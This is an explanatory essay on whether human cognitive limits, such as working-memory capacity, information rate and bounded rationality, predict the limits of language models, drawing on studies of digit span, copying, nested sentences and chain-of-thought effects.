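# Human minds as a guide to the limits of machine minds

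## What it means to use the human mind as a model

Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that takes in, stores and transforms information. The field took shape in the second half of the twentieth century. Its founders drew on the first digital computers, writing programs that solved problems and treating those programs as models of human thought. People now also reason in the other direction, using what they know about human minds to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what it will never do, and whether anyone will be able to understand or control it. Most of these predictions now concern language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

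People often run three different claims together when they reason like this.

Using the human mind as a model can mean using human limits to predict machine limits. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles on human and artificial cognition and concluded that the two work through comparable mechanisms. They argue that people and machines therefore share strengths and also weaknesses, such as biases, distorted memories and decisions whose reasons are hard to trace.

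Another claim is that human understanding limits what anyone can understand or control. Philosophers call one version cognitive closure, the idea that the human mind is by nature unable to grasp some truths. Tremblay and colleagues mention a practical version. If a system were far more capable than people, it could make decisions faster than they can comprehend them, and ordinary supervision would become unreliable.

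The remaining claim is that machines differ so much in kind from people that neither inference holds. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reject a common argument for this claim. The argument is that language models have a simple training goal, predicting the next piece of text, so their behaviour can be explained by memorised patterns rather than thinking. Keller and Eisenmann say this misunderstands what optimisation can produce.

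Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a machine could make the same memory errors as people and still find proofs that nobody can follow. Another could have nothing in common with the brain and still fail at the same tasks as people, because those tasks are too hard for any system.

Someone can compare machines with people without accepting any of the three. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring AI systems against a sample of adults on ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. They would score what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They think it likely that some human processes are irrelevant to machines and that machines have processes people lack. A comparison like this can measure a machine's limits, but predicting them takes a further argument.

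### The inference from people to machines

That argument is the transfer of a limit, the inference that if human minds have a limit, machine minds will have it too. The full argument has four lines.

1. People have limit L.
2. Cause C produces L in people.
3. The machine shares C.
4. So the machine has L.

In conversation people tend to skip the two middle lines, which leaves a bare argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so we infer that the other has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that this form is too weak because bad arguments fit it as easily as good ones. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd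 to infer that line segments of one length do too. Adding more similarities of this sort would not help, because they have no bearing on the conclusion.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions for accepting an argument from analogy. Her causal condition requires that the known similarities be causally connected to the feature in question, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the second case. Her no-essential-difference condition rules out an analogy once someone has shown that the second case lacks the properties and causes that matter in the first. Anyone who infers a machine's limit from a human one therefore has to say what produces the limit in people and then look for that cause in the machine.

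The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as on the right track but arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that lightning too would be attracted by pointed metal. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but he concluded from it that someone should do the experiment. Likewise, an analogy without a known cause can be a reason to test a machine for a human limit, but it is a poor substitute for the test.

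If a machine lacks C, that removes the reason to expect L, but the machine may still have L because something else produces it. Finding L in a machine also does not prove that C is there. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave ChatGPT the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the subject must say whether each matches the one n steps earlier. They reported a capacity limit "strikingly similar" to the human one. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the task on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all nine were close to perfect. The 2023 scores did resemble human scores, but they were weak evidence of a shared mechanism, given how readily the limit disappeared in later systems of the same general type.

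### What a language model is

Looking for C in a machine requires some idea of what the machine does. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network then adjusts these lists based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A pattern of activity that encodes a thing or an idea, in a network or a brain, is called a representation.

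The network ends by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the predictions fit a huge body of existing text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

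The context window is the text a model can use at once, including the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own output so far. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which can access every token in the window. An older design, the recurrent network, processes text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size.

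A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. Each step enters the context window, so later steps can build on it, much as a person doing a long sum writes down intermediate results.

### Where a limit can come from

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical device that carries out the procedure. In one of his examples, a cash register, the problem is addition, and arithmetic alone guarantees that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. That holds whether cogs, chips or a clerk with a pencil do the adding. How long the addition takes and what makes it go wrong depend on the procedure and the device.

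*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels to people and language models side by side. The levels also help sort limits by cause.

Some limits come from the task. If the available information does not determine the answer, no mind will reliably get it right, however it is built. Such a limit applies to both people and machines given the same task and information, even if they are otherwise unlike.

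Other limits come from training or, in people, from experience, which shape the procedure a mind ends up using. Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, though the task is nearly the same. This is probably because "30" is more frequent than "29" in ordinary text, and a system trained to predict text leans towards frequent answers. The same model decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A person who counts one letter at a time has no such trouble with 29, so nobody would have predicted the model's counting errors by studying how people count.

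Training can also carry a human weakness into a machine, because people wrote most of the text that models learn from. Ku and colleagues note that language models, like people, more readily judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. One possible cause is that models absorb habits of reasoning from human writing, but the resemblance alone does not establish this.

The other limits come from the device, which for a language model has to include the architecture, meaning the fixed layout of the network. The chip itself seldom matters, since the same chip can run networks with entirely different kinds of memory. Ku and colleagues warn that neural networks blur the line between procedure and device, but one of their cases shows why the blur is tolerable. Models that process images, like people forced to take in a scene at a glance, tend to attach the colour of one object to the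 shape of another. The explanation they favour is that both handle many objects at once while reusing the same features to represent them, so similar objects interfere. Neurons and chips have little in common, but people and models share this arrangement and the limit it produces.

### Repeating digits and guessing keys

After hearing a list of digits once, a person can usually repeat about seven. Wang and colleagues showed participants digits one at a time on a screen and measured an average of 6.88. All nine language models they tested perfectly repeated lists of up to twenty digits, the longest in the comparison. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six smaller and older models on lists of up to fifty digits and found nearly perfect repetition throughout.

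The seven-item limit does not transfer to a language model because it comes from human working memory, the small store that holds information while a person reasons with it. A language model has the whole list in its context window when it answers and can consult any part of it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a human-like memory limit would make models score like people. They gave each model a memory with four slots, let it write a short note in each, and then made it answer from the notes alone. Scores moved sharply towards the human range. On a scale where 1 means that people and models have identical distributions of scores, one small model gained 0.61 on the digit task. Instructing the models to behave like human participants had changed nothing on that task. The models with four slots did not always forget in the same pattern as people, so the match was incomplete, but the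 result is good evidence that the size of the memory store mostly explains the human scores.

The same division exists among machines. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with networks that, like recurrent networks, have a fixed-size memory. Suppose that memory can be in N different states and the network must copy strings of n symbols from an alphabet of k symbols, which makes kⁿ possible strings. Once the network has read the string, its output depends only on the state of its memory, so it can reproduce at most N different strings. Its error rate on random strings is therefore at least 1 − N/kⁿ. A memory with 1,000 states has enough for every three-digit string, but it must fail on at least 90% of four-digit strings. A small transformer is not subject to this bound because its usable memory grows with the text. When Jelassi and colleagues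 trained both kinds of network on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, the fixed-memory networks' accuracy dropped to zero almost at once, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

A transformer language model can copy thousands of tokens from its context window, but not dependably. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading models fell as strings made up of two symbols grew from 128 tokens to about 4,000, and *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) finds that even the strongest model in its comparison falls well short of perfect exact copying. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives part of the explanation. If each token has a small chance e of going wrong, the chance of copying n tokens without error is roughly (1 − e)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, a copy of seven tokens succeeds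 more than 99% of the time and a copy of 4,000 about 2% of the time.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models which copy random strings accurately make mistakes on strings of one repeated character. When given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third. Jelassi and colleagues found that the transformers they trained keep their place while copying by matching the last few tokens against the same sequence earlier in the text. The failures fit this procedure, because matching can't distinguish one position from another in a run of identical characters. People find a list easier to remember when it repeats. The models do have a copying limit, but it has a different cause from the human one and affects different strings.

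If the list of digits is replaced with a secret key of 128 binary digits, generated by a fair random process, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A person with no information about the key has a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing it on the first attempt, and so does any language model, present or future. We can know this without comparing brains with transformers, because the limit comes from the task and so applies to machines as well as people.

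### Limits in principle and limits in practice

The example of the key also shows two senses of "cannot". A limit in principle is one that no amount of time and memory could overcome. The odds on a single guess are such a limit, because the guesser has no information that bears on the answer and would do no better after thinking for a thousand years. A limit in practice is one that can't be overcome with the time and memory available. If the guesser may try one key after another and check each, the search will eventually succeed, but trying them all at a billion billion keys per second would take about eleven trillion years. That protects the key well enough, but the obstacle is now the amount of time needed.

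Most of the limits described so far are limits in practice. People can get past the seven-digit limit with pencil and paper, and a language model with a lower error rate can make longer copies. Even the theorem about fixed-memory networks describes a practical limit, because it holds for a given size of memory, and engineers can increase the size. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 ordinary computer numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens.

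People and computers differ most in time and memory, which are also where computers change fastest. A limit in practice measured in people is therefore a poor guide to machines unless the machines have similar time and memory. A limit in principle need not apply to every mind either. Cognitive closure, if it exists, would be a limit in principle caused by the human kind of mind. More time and paper would not remove it, but a mind of another kind might not have it.

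## Where human cognitive limits come from

The case for expecting a human limit to apply to machines depends on what causes that limit. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human thought to three causes: people have little time to learn, each person has one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

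Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton University, argues that these limitations determine what kinds of problems a human mind has to solve, and that much of what seems typical of human intelligence is a good way of solving them. Other animals have the same limitations, which come largely from being biological organisms. The limitations also make each other worse. A short life leaves less time to make up for slow computation, and people can't easily use each other's computation because their brains aren't directly connected.

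### Time, computation and communication

A human lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, so people have to learn from limited data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived long enough to see them. Griffiths argues that people can learn from so few examples only because they have good inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. A newborn gazelle, which can run shortly after birth, relies heavily on inductive bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. On this account, human biases come from evolution, which reflects far more experience than any individual has.

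The length of a life also affects when it is best to stop exploring. Someone with one evening left in a town should eat at the best restaurant they know, but someone who has just moved there should try several, because they can use what they learn for years. Griffiths therefore expects people to explore more when they are young, which may help to explain why humans have a childhood.

Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every scrambled cube, but these solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The whole method fits in a short booklet, and a brain can carry it out.

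Griffiths explains language and teaching as consequences of limited communication. People can't copy their knowledge directly into another mind, so learners need lessons. A teacher who picks good examples helps a learner make better use of a short life, and writing preserves a person's knowledge after they die. Institutions such as scientific journals let many people work on a problem too big for one person.

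Griffiths also describes how a group can overcome the limits of its members' reasoning. Suppose each person believes one hypothesis, and each new generation tends to learn from the people whose hypotheses best explained the evidence they saw. The share of people who believe a hypothesis comes to approximate its probability given all the evidence, although nobody has seen all of it. Computer scientists use the same procedure, called a particle filter, to divide a large calculation among many small processors.

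These arguments concern what a good solution would look like under the three constraints, and they don't establish how language or teaching arose. Language may have developed partly so that people could negotiate and coordinate. Griffiths replies that people who could see into each other's minds wouldn't need to negotiate in words, so even this explanation depends on communication being limited.

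### The cost of thinking

The idea that limited computation shapes human thought is older than Griffiths's paper. In the 1950s the American economist Herbert Simon criticised theories in which people compare every option and choose the best one. He thought that people lack both the information and the computing power to do this, and he called the more limited rationality they are capable of bounded rationality. He also proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they look through the options until they find one that is good enough. For example, a house buyer satisfices by taking the first three-bedroom house they can afford.

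Simon's proposal leaves open how good is good enough. Falk Lieder and Griffiths take up that question in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). A resource-rational person makes the best use of limited time and computing power, which means counting thinking itself as a cost. If c is a way of thinking about a decision, its value is

V(c) = maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

Here a is an action, x is an outcome and u(x) is how much the person values that outcome. E_c is the average value the person expects, given the probabilities they reach by thinking in way c. The first term is the expected value of the action that looks best after that thinking, and the second is the resources that thinking used. In classical theories of rational choice, the person maximises only the first term.

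Suppose someone is choosing between two phone contracts, and the better one would save them $40. Comparing the monthly prices takes 2 minutes and identifies the better contract 80% of the time. Reading all the terms takes 30 minutes and identifies it 95% of the time. If a minute is worth 30 cents, comparing prices is the better method on average. Reading all the terms becomes better if the saving is large enough or a minute is worth little enough.

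| Situation | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving of $40, time at 30 cents a minute | $32 − $0.60 = $31.40 | $38 − $9 = $29.00 |
| Saving of $400, time at 30 cents a minute | $320 − $0.60 = $319.40 | $380 − $9 = $371.00 |
| Saving of $40, time at 0.3 cents a minute | $32 − $0.01 = $31.99 | $38 − $0.09 = $37.91 |

A person who uses the quick method in the first situation will choose the wrong contract one time in five, but will still do better on average than someone who reads all the terms. An observer who sees only the wrong choices may call the person irrational. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, apply this reasoning to three habits that psychologists have usually treated as errors: judging outcomes against a reference point, choosing differently when given the same options again, and sticking with an earlier choice. They suggest all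 three may be sensible ways of saving mental resources. Sticking with an earlier choice, for instance, avoids the work of examining each new situation.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers often can't measure how demanding thinking is independently of the behaviour they are explaining. If they choose a value after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any mistake look like an efficient use of limited mental resources. The theory is more convincing where experimenters can make thinking easier or harder, for instance by adding time pressure, and predict how people's methods will change.

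If a human bias comes from the time and effort that thinking takes, a machine that needs much less of both has no such reason to share it. The machine in the last row of the table should read all the terms. It might still have the bias if it picked it up from human writing.

### How much people can hold in mind

Psychologists have measured several limits on human cognition. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners heard a tone and had to say which one of a set it was. As the set grew, they began to confuse the tones, and the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgement. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 2.5 bits is enough to tell about six tones apart.

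Miller found that memory for lists works differently. People can repeat about seven items, but an item can be any familiar unit, which he called a chunk. Chunks can contain very different amounts of information. Someone who has learned to read binary digits in groups of three can turn 101 into 5 and 011 into 3. Seven of these new digits stand for 21 binary digits, so the person remembers three times as much with about the same number of chunks.

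The psychologist Nelson Cowan argues in *The Magical Mystery Four* that the central memory store holds fewer than seven items, and puts its capacity at three to five meaningful items in young adults. How much people can repeat depends on the task, because they can rehearse a list silently or group its items. When people had to say "the" over and over, which prevented rehearsal, they remembered about three units, whether these were single words or word pairs they had already learned.

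Reasoning usually requires people to relate the things they have in mind to each other, which is harder than listing them. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using graphs of statistical interactions. If a drug helps young patients more than old ones, there is a two-way interaction between drug and age. If that difference is larger among women than among men, there is a three-way interaction. The experimenters chose interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller problems, so they have to consider all the variables together.

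Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence fell too. It also warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves things out, and so make a wrong decision.

The result is stronger evidence about how much people can consider at once than about what they can eventually work out. Like the seven-digit limit, the four-variable limit is a practical one. Chunking, diagrams and written notes all help people deal with more variables, and a computer can easily calculate a five-way interaction.

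### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to type random characters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

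Slow fingers don't explain the figure, because people are also slow when they only have to study something. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion needed 5.5 seconds to study the cube, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. One memory record holder memorised a shuffled deck of cards at about 18 bits a second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5.

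The figure of 10 is approximate, and Zheng and Meister list some measurements that are several times higher. They give 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects during half a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, the processes that select what a person attends to, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second. They based this on how accurately people answered as the stimuli varied in uncertainty and viewing time.

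The rate may not be constant either. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied tasks in which people follow what they see with a movement. They separated the part of the movement that people could predict from the part that corrected errors, since only surprises require new information. The corrections carried more information when the task was harder. This suggests that people in easier tasks were working below their maximum, as a theory in which people avoid unnecessary effort would predict.

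Even if the true figure is 50 bits a second, it is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and that an eye's six million cones can together transmit 1.6 billion. They don't know why so little of this reaches behaviour. Part of the explanation is that the eye processes all areas of an image at once, while people seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that it is a deep mystery why they can't.

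The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025, he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply to Zheng and Meister, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

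Much of this disagreement is about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. The estimate is therefore reasonable for deliberate choices but too low as a measure of everything the brain does to control a body.

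At this rate of 10 bits a second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, over 80 years. Zheng and Meister assume 100 years without sleep and still get less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections can store up to 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. If they are right, time limits how much a person can learn long before storage does.

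This estimate assumes that very little information enters the brain without passing through conscious perception. Zheng and Meister defend the assumption with experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this new range requires only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is good evidence that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it covers only one property of what the kittens saw. The 2 gigabytes are best read as an estimate of what a person can deliberately learn, not of everything that experience does to a brain.

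### Taking the constraints away

Developers train current language models on trillions of words. At five bits a word, as in the typing example, one trillion words contain 5 trillion bits, about 300 times the lifetime figure for a person. In a similar comparison in 2020, Griffiths noted that a person would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to produce the training text of GPT-3, an early large language model. A person doesn't have time to read everything on a subject, but this limit does not apply to a system that can process many texts at once.

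Machines also need not share the strengths that people developed because of the constraint. A machine with plenty of data can do without human inductive biases, and Griffiths notes that engineers often find it easier to gather more data than to design good biases. But large amounts of data can also produce fast learning. In metalearning, a training procedure adjusts a network across many tasks until it can learn a new one from a few examples. Griffiths compares the long adjustment to evolution and the brief learning that follows to a human life. Language models can also often pick up a task from a few examples in the context window, as people do, but only after training on far more text than any person could read.

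*Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* points out that the skull limits the size of a brain, whereas a machine's owners can add hardware when it needs more computing power. With enough computation, a machine can plan all the way to its final goal without setting intermediate ones. Griffiths uses this to explain why Go experts have found some of AI systems' moves alien. The experts looked for the goal behind a move, but the system had chosen it for a small expected advantage many moves later.

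Language models break problems into parts even when they have a great deal of hardware. The network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it may have to spread a long problem over many tokens by writing a chain of thought. This fits Griffiths's explanation, because computation within each step is limited. More hardware also doesn't remove limits that come from the task itself. At the speed assumed earlier, a million machines would need about eleven million years to try every 128-digit binary key.

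The third constraint, on communication, largely disappears when a machine can be copied. A network with 50 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A typical American home, which downloads 262 million bits a second according to the New York Times, could receive the network in about 51 minutes. Reading the same file aloud at 13 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's figure for comfortable narration, would take nearly 2,000 years. Copies can also gain experience in parallel and use it to train a single system, so losing one machine need not mean losing what it learned.

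Copying an AI system adds workers, but identical copies have the same gaps in their knowledge and may make the same mistakes. Copies that work on different parts of a project have different text in their context windows, so they have to exchange information, often in ordinary language. Griffiths says that AI systems need language and teaching only if they consist of separate agents that can't share their contents directly. Designers can build systems this way even when the hardware doesn't require it.

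Some machines face all three human constraints. Griffiths's example is a space probe that must act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth. It has to learn from the data it can gather, using only the computer on board. He would expect such a probe to think more like a person than a machine in a data centre would, although both may run on similar chips.

### What limits machines instead

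Machines can learn only from data that someone has collected or that they can generate. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human Go players, could play many human lifetimes of simulated games because the rules of Go are simple and a computer can apply them exactly. Machines can't generate data this way when the facts come from slow or expensive observation. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology as sciences in which data is very limited, and notes that software that adapts to a new user also has to learn from little data. Extra computing power can help a system learn more from the data it has, but can't replace missing measurements.

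Energy is another constraint. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, says that the human brain runs on 20 watts, while AI often needs enormous amounts of energy. At that rate, a brain uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours in 80 years. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses the same amount in under nine minutes, although it may be serving many people at once.

Physics allows computers to become far more efficient. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that the brain uses only 1.26 times this minimum for computing and communication, while modern computers use about a billion times their own minimum. The brain figure comes from a simplified model of its circuits, and the paper calls its calculation of the minimum a rough reference. Still, the gap is so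 large that energy seems to be a practical limit for machines, which better hardware could greatly relax.

Moving data between chips also takes time and energy. The largest networks don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide them among many, and chips often have to wait for each other's results. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a chip that completes a billion steps a second waits at least a hundred steps for a signal from another chip 30 metres away. Some work also has to happen in order. If 5% of a job can't be divided, the whole job can't run more than 20 times faster, however many chips share the rest. Machines communicate much faster than people, but they too lose time when they divide a problem.

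Long inputs cause a further difficulty for language models. A transformer gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the token that matters gets 1,000 times as much weight as each of the others. Among 100 tokens it receives 91% of the attention, but among 100,000 it receives only 1%. Real models combine many such calculations and can learn to concentrate the weights more strongly, so the loss need not be this severe. Still, this dilution may be one reason why leading models copy long strings less accurately than short ones. Long inputs also take more computation, because doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens in a standard transformer.

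## Tests of whether human limits reappear in language models

The cause of a human limit may give researchers reason to expect the same limit in a machine, but they still have to test for it. Psychologists have collected many tasks on which people make predictable mistakes, and researchers now give some of these tasks to language models. The scores can be misleading, because a person or a machine may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a student who knows French well may fail a listening exam because the loudspeaker was broken.

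### What makes a comparison fair

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Some machines come close to human accuracy but fail in ways no person would. Such a failure may reflect a deep difference in ability or a superficial feature of the test.

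Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. They also recommend using unpublished test questions, since a model may have been trained on published ones. They warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

Testing humans and language models under identical conditions can still favour one side. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of judging language models by human standards without good reason. Auxiliary oversight means missing a side factor that stops a model from showing an ability it has. For instance, an examiner who allows only one-word answers may underrate a model that needs to write out its working. Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a model's method as not genuine because people do the task differently. An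 example is refusing to count correct multiplication as multiplication because the steps were not the ones taught in school.

Comparisons can also go wrong by overestimating humans. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals or machines against an inflated view of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics examine the machine's score sceptically but seldom ask how the human performance used for comparison was chosen and scored. Tremblay and colleagues similarly argue that people who dismiss language models as mere pattern matchers are comparing them with an ideal of logical reasoning that humans rarely meet.

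Tremblay and colleagues are right that the human side of the comparison needs checking, but their review is weak evidence that any particular limit transfers. They wrote a narrative review, interpreting the literature instead of pooling its results statistically, and they set out to support the case that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike". They say that people and machines both rely on statistics, association and approximation, but this would be true of many systems with quite different weaknesses, so it is too broad to predict a specific mistake.

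### Practice with nested sentences

People find it hard to follow a sentence that has another sentence inside it. In "The paintings that the thief beside the guards steals are fakes," the verb "steals" has to agree with "thief", which is singular, although the nouns on either side are plural. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight transformer language models on sentences like this in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* The models were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. When a phrase such as "beside the guards" separated them, the models did worse than chance in the hardest condition, which had a singular noun among plural ones. People had done better in an earlier experiment, so the result looked like a limit specific to machines.

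Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the human participants had received much more help than the models. The participants had instructions, 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, and feedback after every answer throughout the experiment. The models saw only the beginning of each test sentence. Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares this to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. A model trained to continue all kinds of internet text, including jokes and careless comments, has no reason to assume that the next sentence should be grammatical.

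He therefore put a few correct sentences before each question. Without them, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two short examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. A model one-tenth the size also outperformed people when given the same examples.

The examples seem to have mainly shown the model what kind of text was wanted, rather than teaching it grammar it had been missing. When Lampinen used eight examples that contained no nested sentences, the model still did much better than people in the hardest condition. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after their practice session. Only 55 people finished the experiment, and each saw the hardest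 type five times, which is too little data to determine how much they learned along the way.

The comparison is still inexact, because the people were tested in Italian and the models in English, and people could wait until the end of a sentence before reporting an error. But the original evidence no longer supports the claim that transformers can't handle nested sentences. The models did share people's difficulty with deeper nesting. When Lampinen added another level, Chinchilla made noticeably more errors, though still fewer than people made on the easier sentences. The result doesn't show whether a model could learn to handle nested sentences from the amount of language a person hears.

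### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

Researchers can also use human results to predict what a model will do. People usually benefit from thinking a problem through, but psychologists have found tasks that people do worse on when they think in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought also harms language models on six of these tasks. They compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first.

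| Task | Likely reason that thinking harms people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern | Words describe the pattern badly | Accuracy fell in seven of eight models; GPT-4o went from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | A description loses visual detail | Accuracy fell in all six models; GPT-4o went from 64% to 51.2% |
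| Learning labels that include exceptions | People look for a simple rule | All three models learned more slowly; GPT-4o took 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | People without training in logic explain the contradiction away | Mixed; on one set of statements GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Claude 3 Opus fell from 62.7% to 58.8% |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt before water reaches the rim | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change in five models |
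| Choosing the best of four flats | There are too many facts to remember | Mostly better; with a clear best flat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% |

In the letter task, a model saw 15 strings that followed a pattern and had to judge whether a new string also followed it. Half of the new strings broke the pattern by a single letter. GPT-4o scored 94% when it answered directly. Liu and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that always reasons before answering, and it scored 57.7% on the same problems, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This gap of 36.3 percentage points is the largest in the experiment, but reasoning may not account for all of it because the two models differ. The 23.1-point drop when GPT-4o reasoned is a better measure of the effect of reasoning because it compares the model with itself.

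The task with exceptions shows more clearly what went wrong. Models sorted ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess, and went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had its own number plate, so a model could get all ten right by remembering which plate belonged to which group. GPT-4o did this within two or three rounds when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. People asked to explain their answers had also tended to look for a rule. Reasoning did no harm when Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match number plates, so the models could do the task this way but didn't by default.

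Liu and colleagues attribute the other three results to differences between people and models. The people who struggled with contradictions had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal about it. In the water task, people do better by imagining the movement. Models probably can't do this, so they lost little by reasoning in words, and their accuracy stayed between 31% and 42% with or without it. People choosing a flat had seen 48 statements for four seconds each and could remember only a general impression. The models had 320 statements in the context window and could add up the advantages of each flat.

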